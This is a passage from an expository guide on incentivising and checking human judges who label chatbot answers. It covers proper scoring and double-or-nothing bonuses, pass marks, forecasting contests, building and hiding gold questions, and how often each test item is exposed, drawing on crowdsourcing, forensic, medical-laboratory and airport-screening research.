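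Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people do so. They told students the chance that a computer would pick a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report the chance of red. The correct report was the number they had been told. A report of *q* gave a student a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − *q*² chance if it was blue.

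One group saw these winning chances for every report they considered. They often gave false reports, which tended towards 50%. A group that did not see the chances gave far fewer false reports and showed no such tendency. Students in a third group learned the chances gradually from feedback after each round. They began as truthful as the group that did not see the chances and ended as inaccurate as the group that saw them from the start.

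When the chance of red is 80%, an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of 70% changes these to 91% and 51%, which lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. The false report looks better to someone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue, because it loses five points if the urn is red and gains fifteen if it is blue. When Danz and colleagues gave students a calculator for the overall chance, false reports no longer tended towards 50%, but they remained common. Danz and colleagues also offered the same pairs of chances as a plain choice, without asking for any belief, and most people still did not pick the best pair.

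In their 2020 working paper, *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found an error rate above 40% when students had clear information about the incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias towards the centre, though reanalysing the same data cannot show that other people would behave the same way. The problem extends beyond this one rule. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review of experimental tests, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

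Such distortions can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants had no information about the payment numbers, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain the difference in entry, as in the original study. When participants had this information, the confidence gap disappeared from the data.

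The simplest response for an organiser is to tell judges truthfully that an honest report gives them the best chance of the bonus, and to leave the payoff table out of the main instructions. It would be wrong to refuse the details to anyone who asks. Judges on a long job will learn the numbers from their payments anyway, as the students with feedback did, so the organiser should also occasionally test them with questions whose probability is known, such as the urn question. If reports on those questions drift towards 50%, the other reports have probably drifted too.

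### Double or nothing

Many tasks don't need judges to report a full probability. It may be enough for them to answer when they are fairly sure and skip otherwise, which keeps guesses out of the data. Judges who can skip without penalty can pick the easy items, as the previous section explained, but the organiser can make skipping reduce their pay.

Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule for this purpose. The organiser chooses a threshold *T*, the confidence above which a judge should answer. The bonus starts at a fixed amount. Each gold question the judge gets right multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*, each skipped one leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. With *T* = ½, three gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with every right answer.

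To see why the rule works, suppose a judge has a bonus of *M* and a probability *p* of being right about the next gold question. Skipping the question leaves the bonus at *M*. If the judge answers, the bonus becomes *M*/*T* for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, an average of *p* × *M*/*T*. This average is greater than *M* exactly when *p* is greater than *T*, so that is when answering is better. The judge does not know which questions are gold, so the same reasoning applies to all of them.

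Other rules also make judges skip at the right point. One could add up fixed amounts: a full share of the maximum for each right answer, *T* times that share for each skip, and nothing for a wrong answer. Shah and Zhou single out their own rule by adding what they call a "no-free-lunch" condition. It requires the lowest possible payment when every gold question the judge attempted is wrong. The condition looks mild, since it does not apply to a judge with one wrong answer and nine right ones, but it leaves only double or nothing:

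1. A judge whose confidence is exactly *T* must gain nothing by answering instead of skipping. Whatever happens on the other gold questions, *T* × (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) must therefore equal the pay for skipping.
2. Take a judge with one wrong answer who skipped the rest. By the no-free-lunch condition, the bonus is zero.
3. Now suppose this judge had answered a second gold question instead of skipping it. By step 1, the payments for getting it right and getting it wrong must average to zero. Payments cannot be negative, so both are zero.
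4. Repeating step 3 for a third question and so on shows that one wrong answer always brings the bonus to zero.
5. With zero in place of "pay if wrong", step 1 says that a right answer pays 1/*T* times as much as a skip, which is the multiplication rule.

Guessing therefore pays badly. With three two-option gold questions and a maximum payment of 80 cents, someone who answers at random earns 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents under the additive rule. The gap widens quickly with more gold questions. Shah and Zhou also prove that no other rule that makes judges skip at the threshold pays random guessers less.

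On an item with two options, a judge's confidence in the likelier answer is never below 50%, so judges will skip only if *T* is above ½. With *T* = ¾, the bonus in the same example starts at about 34 cents, which a judge can collect by skipping everything. Shah and Zhou prove that no rule can pay the minimum to a judge who skips everything and still give honest judges the right incentive to skip.

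The rule is also risky for good judges. A judge who is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten gold questions wrong, and so of losing the entire bonus. If the answer key is wrong on even one gold question, every judge who answers that question correctly loses the bonus. The rule therefore works best with a few gold questions that the organiser has checked thoroughly. An extension lets judges mark an answer as "moderately sure", so that a mistake costs them only part of the bonus.

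Shah and Zhou tried the rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, ranging from labelling images to transcribing speech. For each task they asked for 35 workers under an ordinary payment per correct answer, 35 under double or nothing with a skip option, and 35 under the version with several levels of confidence. Workers under the new rules made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, for similar or lower total pay in most tasks. Some improvement is bound to happen when people skip the questions they find hard, so it is more useful to compare the answers combined by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. Those answers also had fewer errors under the skip version in most cases, often half as many or fewer.

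The experiment cannot separate the effect of the payment rule from that of the skip button, because workers on ordinary pay could not skip. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and doubt that people who see a payment rule for only a few minutes respond to the exact amounts it sets. A trial that gave everyone the skip button and varied only the payment rule would show how much the multiplication adds to the effect of the button.

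### Why a pass mark pulls effort down to the mark

Most organisers use a simpler rule, paying a fixed bonus to anyone who gets enough gold questions right. Comparing the chances of reaching a 70% pass mark at different levels of accuracy shows the weakness of this rule.

| Judge's accuracy | Chance of passing with 10 gold questions | Chance of passing with 100 gold questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 51% | 17% |
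| 70% | 65% | 55% |
| 75% | 78% | 90% |
| 80% | 88% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% | almost 100% |

With 100 gold questions, a judge who improves from 70% to 75% accuracy raises their chance of a bonus by 35 percentage points. Improving from 80% to 90% raises it by less than one point. More gold questions measure accuracy better, but they also let a judge estimate more precisely how much care is enough to earn the bonus.

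Liu and colleagues worked out what a judge will do in this position when the organiser examines *n* gold questions:

1. The judge weighs what a little more care adds to the expected bonus against what it costs.
2. The addition is greatest close to the mark and falls away on both sides in a bell curve. The width of the bell shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.
3. The judge stops on the upper side of the bell, where a little more care would cost as much as it adds.
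4. As *n* grows, the bell narrows and the stopping point slides down towards the mark. Its distance above the mark shrinks in proportion to √(log *n* / *n*).

When each checked answer gets a quality score that varies around the judge's level of effort with a standard deviation of 1, the distance has a simple formula:

distance above the mark = √[(ln *n* + 2 ln(*W*/*c*) − ln 2π) / *n*].

Here *W* is the value of the bonus to the judge and *c* is the cost of one more unit of effort at the stopping point. If *W* is ten times *c*, the judge stops 0.27 above the mark with 100 gold questions (*n* = 100) and 0.15 above it with 400. *W* appears inside a logarithm, so doubling the bonus with 100 gold questions raises the distance only from 0.27 to 0.30. Spending more on the bonus is therefore a poor way to get judges to exceed the mark.

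Judges who adjust their effort stay close to the pass mark, so their chance of failing by bad luck falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold questions. If their effort stayed at a fixed level above the mark, that chance would fall exponentially as *n* grew. Liu and colleagues prove that no pass-mark bonus can guarantee a faster rate while keeping effort at the level the organiser wants. The organiser's loss, compared with being able to see effort directly, shrinks at the same rate, so going from 100 to 400 gold questions cuts it by a factor of about 2.3.

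The organiser can do better by paying for each gold question a judge gets right. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), the loss under this linear pay shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so using four times as many gold questions cuts it to a quarter. No other payment rule makes the loss shrink at a faster rate.

The comparison assumes that judges dislike risk, that each further step in quality takes at least as much effort as the last, and that judges can adjust their effort finely. If judges do not mind risk, a single checked answer would be enough and the theorem is of little use. *How Humans Help LLMs* cites an earlier result by Frick and colleagues for judges who can choose only among a few levels of effort, such as reading the text or not reading it. In that case the pass mark is better, because the loss falls exponentially, faster than under linear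 pay. The theorem gives rates of improvement, not amounts, so it cannot show which rule is better with 20 gold questions. Ho and colleagues found that the exact standard mattered little, which is a reason not to expect large effects in short tasks.

Liu and colleagues say that a pass mark gives the organiser clearer control over the level of effort. An organiser who wants 85% accuracy should set the mark slightly below 85%, rather than at 70% in the hope that people will exceed it. But people who cannot get near 85% then have no reason to try, as the 65% row of the table suggests for a mark of 70%. A sensible compromise is to pay a small amount for every right gold answer and keep a low pass mark only to remove judges who are guessing.

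### Forecasting contests

Many organisers rank forecasters and give the best a prize, instead of paying everyone for their scores. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world affairs, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference. One large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments and is easier to administer.

A proper scoring rule no longer encourages honest reports in such a contest, because each forecaster wants the highest score, not just a high one. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning the prize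 to 80%.

Forecasters do reason this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. The organiser of such a contest gets forecasts designed to win, and forecasters spend time studying their rivals that they could have spent studying the events.

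*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that forecasters can still gain by misreporting when a contest has many events. A forecaster who is far ahead can gain by moving reports towards everyone else's, much as a sports team with a big lead slows the game down. People had long assumed that the problem fades with many events because luck then matters less.

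Suppose 32 independent events each have a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster knows this while all the others say 50%. Under the quadratic rule, honestly reporting 90% for each event beats the others if at least 23 events happen, while reporting 70% beats them if at least 20 do. Reporting 70% lowers the expected score from 0.91 to 0.87 per event but raises the chance of winning. Monroe and colleagues prove that the incentive to misreport remains however many events there are. They also find that two forecasters will stay roughly honest if both think they could win and neither can predict the other's reports well.

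Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if it always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes. Their remedy is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance. With *n* forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others).

A forecaster cannot influence the others' scores, so she can best raise her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which under a proper rule means reporting honestly. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

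Those figures also show that the lottery hardly favours the better forecaster. Nobody's chance can exceed 2/*n*, or 2% in a field of 100. Witkowski and colleagues adapt the lottery to contests with many events by holding a separate one for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance then approaches certainty as the number of events grows, provided the events are independent. Honest reporting remains the best strategy only if forecasters also believe that learning about one event would not change their forecasts for the others. Questions about the same election would not meet that condition.

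The lottery may need a large number of events. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *WOMAC* that the number grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, compared with log *n* for an ordinary contest among honest forecasters. They know of no significant competition that has used such a lottery, and suggest that organisers dislike choosing a winner partly at random.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose scoring each forecaster, without a lottery, against a combination of the other forecasters' reports, weighted by how well those reports fit the outcomes. Someone who gives a 6% chance to an event with a true chance of 5% then loses little if the event occurs, because the combined forecast may also be low, at say 4%. On real forecasting data, this score predicted people's later performance better than the ordinary score did. It is less certain whether the score also makes honest reporting the best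 strategy. They prove that it does in an idealised contest where the organiser knows the true probabilities, but find their actual method hard to analyse.

Exaggeration does not always make the combined forecast less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They add that some other methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

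An organiser who needs each person's real probability should pay everyone according to their own score and keep any prize for the top rank small. This also applies to a labelling project that gives a bonus to the ten judges who score best on stated confidence, because its judges are in a contest too.

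## Writing a hidden answer key

Time settles a forecast, but nothing that happens later will show whether a chatbot's answer contained an error. An organiser who wants to pay for accuracy in such a job has to write gold questions before the work starts. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Draw candidate questions at random from the ordinary items.
2. Have at least three experts answer them separately, keep the ones on which they agree, and record how many drop out.
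3. Compare the remaining questions with the ordinary items in format, length and difficulty.
4. Balance the answers, writing new questions where one answer is scarce.
5. Try the questions on a few careful people and correct the key.
6. Once the job is running, let judges dispute the key.

### Finding questions with certain answers

Liu and colleagues derive two requirements from their model of paid judging. The answer to a gold question must be certain, and the question must look like the ordinary items. If careful people would split evenly over a question, a judge's answer cannot show whether the judge thought about it or guessed. One unsuitable question they give is which of two chatbot answers has better tips for attending a seminar, when both advise the reader to arrive in good time, take notes and ask questions.

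To find high-certainty items among thousands, Liu and colleagues use a *reward model*, an AI model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. If the model gives a probability *P* that people prefer the first answer, its certainty is the distance between *P* and ½. The organiser ranks the items by certainty, takes those at the top and asks experts to remove any bad ones.

Liu and colleagues tried this on six existing collections of preferences. In most of them, the model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on the 10% of items it was most certain about. These results make the model look a little better than it is, because the recorded preferences in one collection came from GPT-4 instead of people, and the researchers had filtered another to remove every pair in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

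A more practical drawback is that items an AI model answers with high confidence are probably easy, and a judge who pastes them into a chatbot will probably get them right. An organiser worried about this also needs sentinel items, where they know the AI assistant's suggestion is wrong.

Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes how to draw gold questions from the job itself. The system picks items based on the judges' answers and how accurate those judges have been, and later drops questions that prove too subjective. This saves expert time, but a mistake shared by the most accurate judges would end up in the key.

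### Checking the key and letting judges dispute it

Suppose each expert is right on 95% of two-option items. A key written by one expert would have about five wrong answers in 100. If three experts answer the same 100 questions and make their mistakes independently, they will all agree on about 86, with about a 1% chance that any of those 86 answers is wrong. Real experts often share training and therefore mistakes, so the true risk is higher. Choosing experts with different backgrounds and hiding their answers from one another helps reduce it.

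The 14 questions that drop out are likely to be harder than average, so the remaining gold set is easier than the job. The organiser can recover some of the dropped questions by letting the experts discuss their disagreements. If one expert overlooked a sentence, the question can stay. If the experts still disagree, the question cannot be gold, but their disagreement may mean that the instructions are unclear.

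If a key of 100 answers had five wrong, a judge with 90% accuracy would score about 86%. That does little harm if the organiser pays a small amount for each right answer, but a lot if one mistake cancels the bonus.

Judges will find errors in the key that the experts missed, because more judges than experts see each question. When a judge is marked wrong on a gold question, the organiser can show the expected answer and invite an objection. An expert who did not write the key should rule on the objection. If the judge was right, the organiser should correct the key and rescore everyone who answered the question.

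The organiser can also look for bad questions without waiting for objections. Suppose seven judges, each right on 90% of items, have answered a gold question of ordinary difficulty. If the key is right, four or more of them will get it wrong only about 0.3% of the time. A question with that many wrong answers is worth rechecking before anyone loses pay over it.

### Making gold questions look like the rest

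Liu and colleagues tested how much the appearance of gold questions matters with 90 people hired through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each person read nine requests to a chatbot and chose the safer of two answers to each. Two of the nine were gold questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line identifying them as attention checks and giving the answer to select.

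| Type of gold question | Accuracy on ordinary items: both gold right | Accuracy on ordinary items: at least one gold wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The realistic questions were better at separating good judges from poor ones. But each person answered only seven ordinary items, so one item was worth 14 points, and the two gaps differ by about four points. The ordinary items also had fairly clear answers. The result favours realistic questions but doesn't show how large their advantage would be in a longer or harder job.

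Instructed questions can also fail careful judges, as an example printed by Liu and colleagues shows. The request was for ways to use social media to make a former partner feel bad. The added instruction was to select the second answer, which explained how to do it, although the task was to select the safer one. A judge who read both answers closely and kept to the original task would have failed. An instructed question can catch people who read nothing, but passing one does not show that a judge can do the job.

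Forensic laboratories have had to think in more detail about making tests look like real casework. According to *Blind testing in firearms* (2022), ordinary proficiency tests differ from casework in their packaging, paperwork and distribution, and examiners know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center hides test cases among real ones. Its staff first studied how evidence reached each section and how that section worked, so that the test cases would follow the same route (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*).

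In a rating job, the equivalents of packaging include file names, formatting, text length and the date an item entered the system. The organiser can test for giveaways by shuffling 20 gold questions with 20 ordinary items and asking a colleague to sort the two kinds apart. A colleague who sorts 28 or more of the 40 correctly has probably noticed something that judges will notice too.

### Blind and declared tests in medical laboratories

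In *proficiency testing*, an outside body sends a laboratory samples whose contents the body already knows, then checks the results. The test can be declared, so that the laboratory knows it is being tested, or blind, with the sample made to look like an ordinary patient's.

In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (2001), Parsons, Reilly and colleagues sent portions of up to 72 batches of blood to as many as 42 certified laboratories. They sent each batch both ways, once as declared test samples and once disguised as routine patient specimens. The laboratories' results were unacceptable for 4.5% of the declared samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones.

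In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse when they did not know they were being tested. Seven of the 22 fell below the 80% standard on disguised samples but passed on declared ones. Parsons and colleagues note that most of the differences were too small to matter clinically, and suggest that an occasional blind test may discourage laboratories from giving test samples special care. Because the blood was the same, the study is good evidence that people handle a known test differently. The difference may be larger or smaller for people labelling text.

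A laboratory can do better on a declared test without being dishonest. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) describes an "averaging problem", in which a laboratory measures a test sample several times and reports the average, though it would measure a real sample only once. Judges who recognise a gold question can do much the same by asking friends. A judge with 80% accuracy who consults two equally accurate friends and takes the majority answer will be right about 90% of the time, if the three make mistakes independently. The organiser would then overestimate how well that judge does alone.

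*Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly, 1999) compared how 188 laboratories identified fungi in declared test samples with how 88 of them identified the same fungi in patients' specimens. Error rates were similar for the common yeast *Candida albicans*, but for several other species they were significantly higher on the patients' specimens. The declared samples were ideal examples grown in the best conditions, which may explain part of the difference. Hiding which samples are tests does not solve this problem.

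Even a perfectly hidden gold question can be so easy that anyone would get it right. The organiser can check for this by comparing how long careful people take over gold and ordinary items. If they take 12 seconds over a gold item and 30 over an ordinary one, accuracy on the gold items will probably overstate accuracy on the ordinary ones.

### Balancing the answers

Always giving the most common answer can score higher than honest work. If 90% of the gold answers are "acceptable", a worker who always answers "acceptable" scores 90%, while a careful judge who is right on 85% of the acceptable items and 85% of the unacceptable ones scores 85%.

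Averaging a judge's accuracy on the two labels removes that advantage, but it works badly when one label is scarce. With 90 acceptable gold questions and 10 unacceptable ones, a single mistake on an unacceptable item lowers a judge's score by five points. An even split measures accuracy on both labels equally well.

Some experimental evidence supports an even split. In a study by Le and colleagues, judges sorted items by relevance and received feedback on gold questions as they worked. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that both individual judges and majority votes did best when every label was equally common in the gold questions.

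The gold questions should also cover each kind of mistake that matters to the organiser. In the example job, a gold set in which every error was a wrong date would not show whether judges can spot an invented quotation. The US nuclear industry's drug-testing rules, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, require something similar of blind samples. At least once a quarter, the samples must include every drug the programme tests for. About 60% must be positive, so a laboratory that reported every specimen as negative would soon fail.

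### How many gold questions

A test must be long enough to fail people who guess and pass people who are good but unlucky. The table shows how often guessers pass and good workers fail when the questions have two options.

| Pass mark | Coin-flipper passes | Judge with 80% accuracy fails |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 32% |
| 14 of 20 | 6% | 9% |
| 35 of 50 | 0.3% | 3% |
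| 70 of 100 | less than 0.01% | 0.6% |

Raising the pass mark from seven to eight keeps out most of the guessers, but it also rejects nearly a third of the good judges. Doubling the number of questions keeps out almost as many guessers, and fewer good judges fail. For an entry quiz, 20 questions are therefore much better than 10 if the organiser can provide them. If not, a lenient 10-question quiz does little harm as long as testing continues during the job.

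Ranking judges takes far more gold questions than catching guessers. Suppose one judge is 80% accurate and another 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organiser would need about 900 gold answers from each. If a leaderboard uses only 30 gold questions per judge, the rankings are mostly due to chance.

Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of answers the judge gives. For a judge who completes about 900 items in the example job, that means about 30. The rule comes from earlier research on estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price. It assumes that the organiser uses gold questions to estimate each judge's quality before combining their answers, and it doesn't account for judges who try to recognise the gold questions. Liu and colleagues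 recommend a set of between a few tens and a hundred, partly because a small set is easier to attack.

Small samples can also fail to reveal rare mistakes. After an initial period, the nuclear industry rules require blind samples equal to at least 1% of specimens (up to 100 samples) or ten samples a quarter, whichever is more. About six in a set of ten are positive, and a laboratory that misses 5% of positive specimens would get all six right 74% of the time.

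The organiser can also use the result to set pay. Ipeirotis (2011), in slides for a talk on crowdsourcing, objects that a pass mark removes people whose work is decent and useful. He proposes paying the full price to judges who meet the required quality and a reduced price to the rest, based on how many judges of their accuracy it would take to reach that quality. It takes nine judges with 70% accuracy, voting independently, to match one with 90%, so the weaker judges would earn a ninth of the full price, which is very little. The calculation is a better argument for training them or giving them easier items.

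### Generating gold questions by program

Experts are expensive, and a long job uses up gold questions quickly. Oleson and colleagues proposed generating the questions with a program. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that this can increase the ratio of gold to ordinary questions without raising costs.

In the example job, a program could change 1967 to 1976 in a chatbot answer that experts have found free of errors. The organiser then knows that the right response to "Does this answer contain a factual error?" is "yes". One checked answer can yield several new questions, and the organiser can decide how many contain each kind of error.

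Generated questions have their own giveaways. A changed date may contradict the next sentence, which makes the error too easy to find. If every planted error is a wrong year, judges will learn to check years and skim the rest. A program should therefore plant different kinds of error, and make harmless edits to other passages so that signs of editing do not reveal the answer. An expert should also check a random sample. If 60 sampled questions have no faults, the organiser can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the whole set are faulty.

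Airports have long used generated test items. A system called *threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or other prohibited object to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots the object and gives immediate feedback. Screeners also see threats more often, which helps because people tend to miss things they rarely see. According to Schwaninger and Wales, the principle is older than airport screening, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it in 1964 in connection with radar monitors and industrial inspection.

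A screener who stopped every bag would catch every planted threat, so the airport has to count false alarms on harmless bags too. Even then, scoring one person fairly is difficult. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) advise pooling the data until the sample is large enough, and using a large library of objects that represents what screeners need to find. A knife lying flat in an almost empty bag is easier to spot than the same knife edge-on behind a laptop, so they also recommend allowing for the difficulty of the object, the angle from which it appears, what overlaps it and how complex the bag is.

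Similarly, in text, a wrong date is easier to spot in a two-line answer than in the middle of a long one. If some judges happen to get more of the hard versions, they will score lower through no fault of their own. The organiser can give everyone the same mix of difficulties, or compare each judge only with others who saw the same questions.

### Showing judges some of the answers

A hidden gold question measures judges without teaching them anything. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried *visible gold*, which shows judges the correct answer and their own mistakes immediately after they submit. The judges did not know beforehand which items were gold.

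The task was to draw a box around every face in photographs containing 1 to 14 faces. The score for each face was the area where the judge's box overlapped the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero. The table shows the average score as a percentage.

| Use of visible gold | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.7 |
| At the start only | 75.5 |
| One gold question for every four others | 75.5 |
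| Often at the start, then less often | 75.7 |
| Improved version | 79.3 |

In the improved version, gold questions also appeared often at first and less often later. A banner showed judges their current accuracy and whether it qualified for a bonus. Anyone who failed a gold question got another one straight away, and the system blocked people who failed three in a row if their average was also too low.

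The comparison group had no gold questions of any kind, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of seeing the answers from the effect of knowing about a test. Some of the gain may also come from a change in who did the work, since the improved version could block weak judges and many judges in the visible gold groups left after a few tasks. Hettiachchi and colleagues regard those departures as a good sign, and they may be good for the organiser, but they mean that the higher average does not show how much any one judge learned.

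Quality fell over time when judges had no gold questions or had them only at the start, but held steady when gold questions continued throughout the job. The schedule that gradually made gold questions less frequent kept quality steady with about 11 per 100 tasks, compared with 20 for the regular schedule. There was no detectable difference between promising judges a bonus for good work and warning them that they would lose future tasks for poor work.

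Visible gold may help with other kinds of work. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an experiment by Gadiraju and colleagues in which training with such questions improved performance by 5% and cut the time taken by 40% across four types of task, including transcribing images and judging the mood of a text. Hettiachchi and colleagues also warn that feedback can bias judges towards the particular examples in the training. For example, judges will look for wrong dates if every visible error is of that kind.

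An organiser who wants to teach judges and also measure their performance should keep two sets of gold questions. Judges can learn the standard from the visible set and dispute its answers. The score should come from the hidden set, because judges who have seen a question's answer can remember it or pass it on. If the organiser reveals a hidden question during a dispute, that question should move to the visible set.

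### When experts disagree

Gold questions reward agreement with the key, which is the same as accuracy only when the key is right. In many rating jobs, experts disagree. Suppose they split 70 to 30 on each two-option question, and the organiser enters the majority answer as correct. A judge who is as good as a typical expert and answers honestly will match the key 70% of the time. On a ten-question test with a pass mark of seven, that judge fails 35% of the time, while someone who has learned to predict the majority view always passes.

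The damage goes beyond losing a few good judges. Judges who hold the minority view are more likely to fail, so those who remain agree with one another more than the original group did. A chatbot trained on their ratings learns from a consensus that the answer key helped to create.

Accepting every answer that an expert gave is fairer, but it weakens the test. If the experts split on a two-option question, everybody passes. If they chose 3 or 4 on a five-point scale, a random guess passes 40% of the time, so the organiser needs more questions to catch people who guess.

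Hettiachchi and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out photographs with doubtful faces, such as statues and cartoon characters. An organiser can leave such items out of the gold questions, but not out of the job itself if they are part of what needs judging. The gold questions can then show whether a judge is paying attention and can handle the clear cases. For the doubtful ones, the organiser has to compare the judge's answers with other people's answers to the same items.

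## Rotating test items and limiting how often each is seen

Even a well-written gold question becomes less useful with repeated use. An organiser has a small set of gold questions and thousands of ordinary items, so each gold question appears far more often than an ordinary item, and each time another judge may remember it. Judges also talk to each other. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, note that crowd workers commonly use web forums to recommend tasks and compare rates of pay, often for innocent reasons. A platform that shows judges the expected answer when they miss a gold question also reveals which question was gold.

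### Exposure in the example job

Checco and colleagues treat a job like the example one, with 2,000 ordinary items and 100 gold questions, as a realistic case. Its 6,000 ordinary answers fill about 667 pages, each with one gold question, and every new judge also takes the ten-question quiz. If each judge completes *k* pages, the average exposure of a gold question is

(667 ÷ 100) × (1 + 10 ÷ *k*).

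| Pages per judge | Judges needed | Times judges see each gold question | Times judges see each ordinary item | Gold questions needed to equalise exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 73 | 3 | about 2,440 |
| 3 | 222 | 29 | 3 | about 960 |
| 9 | 74 | 14 | 3 | about 470 |

The entry quiz causes most of the difference between the rows. When judges leave after one page, the quiz accounts for 6,667 of the 7,333 times a gold question appears. Judges who stay longer still take the quiz only once, so the organiser gets more pages of work per quiz.

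An organiser who cannot keep judges for long can use separate questions for the quiz. With 50 gold questions for the quiz and 50 for the pages, judges see each page question about 13 times, however soon they leave. The quiz questions become overexposed much faster, so passing the quiz should count for little once the job is under way.

Asking more judges to answer each ordinary item does not close the gap. Using six judges per item instead of three would double the number of pages, and so double how often the gold questions are seen.

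### Defences that Checco and colleagues examined

Checco and colleagues ran simulations based on records of real jobs and found that colluding workers could use this difference in exposure to pass the checks with less work. The workers would gain almost nothing, however, if only a tenth of the workforce colluded.

The obvious defence is a larger gold set, but this needs more work from experts, who are expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job, if an expert's time costs a little over four times a crowd worker's. In the example job, raising the number of gold questions from 100 to 470 requires 370 more. If three experts answer each candidate and agree on 86% of them, as in the earlier calculation, they must give about 1,290 answers. At four times the price of a judge's answer, that adds about 86%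 to the cost of the 6,000 ordinary answers.

Another idea is to keep the same gold set and always serve the question that judges have seen least. Checco and colleagues simulated this and found no significant benefit. Random selection already spreads exposure fairly evenly across the gold questions, and serving the least-seen question doesn't lower the average. If 222 judges each answer 13 gold questions from a set of 100, each question is seen about 29 times on average either way.

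Keeping judges longer lowers the average, and people often improve with practice. But a few judges then have a large influence on the results, so one careless or hostile judge does more damage.

Checco and colleagues think the ideal solution is to have a program constantly generate new gold questions, so that no question has to appear twice. The questions must differ substantially, and changing one number in a fixed template is not enough. Designing a good generator therefore takes time and money before the job starts.

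### What people do when they know which questions are gold

The simulations assumed worst-case behaviour by workers. To see what workers actually do, Checco and colleagues ran an experiment with 244 of them from 46 countries. The workers read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and decided whether each one mentioned a size problem, a fit problem, or neither. Each page had five questions, one of them gold. One group worked as usual, a second saw a mark on every gold question, and a third saw unreliable marks that missed a third of the gold questions and showed low confidence in another third.

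People with reliable marks spent longer on the marked questions but did no worse on the others. After the first three pages, which had given them a chance to check that the marks were right, they answered 92% of the unmarked questions correctly, compared with 64% in the group without marks. The two groups spent about the same time on each page. People with unreliable marks worked much like those with none. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing where the tests are may make the work less stressful.

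The size of that improvement is doubtful. In a pilot, people had answered about 90% of the ordinary questions correctly, so the group without marks may have done unusually badly. The organiser also supplied the marks openly, and people who seek them out in secret may use them differently. The five judges in Su Lab's chemical and disease job apparently recognised the gold questions and gave the same answer to everything else. The experiment still shows that a judge who knows the gold questions will not necessarily neglect the rest, so a leaked answer key does not prove that any particular judge has cheated.

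### Memorised questions in computerised exams

Exam organisations ran into the same problem in the 1990s, when they began offering tests on computers almost every day. The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools require, had four paper sittings a year, each with different questions. The computer version reused its questions from one day to the next.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), clients of the exam-coaching company Kaplan said they had heard that lists of questions were available in advance. Kaplan sent 20 employees to take the computerised GRE once each and remember what they could. Together, they collected 70% to 80% of the questions. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, suspended the computer version for a week and promised to show each question to a smaller share of students.

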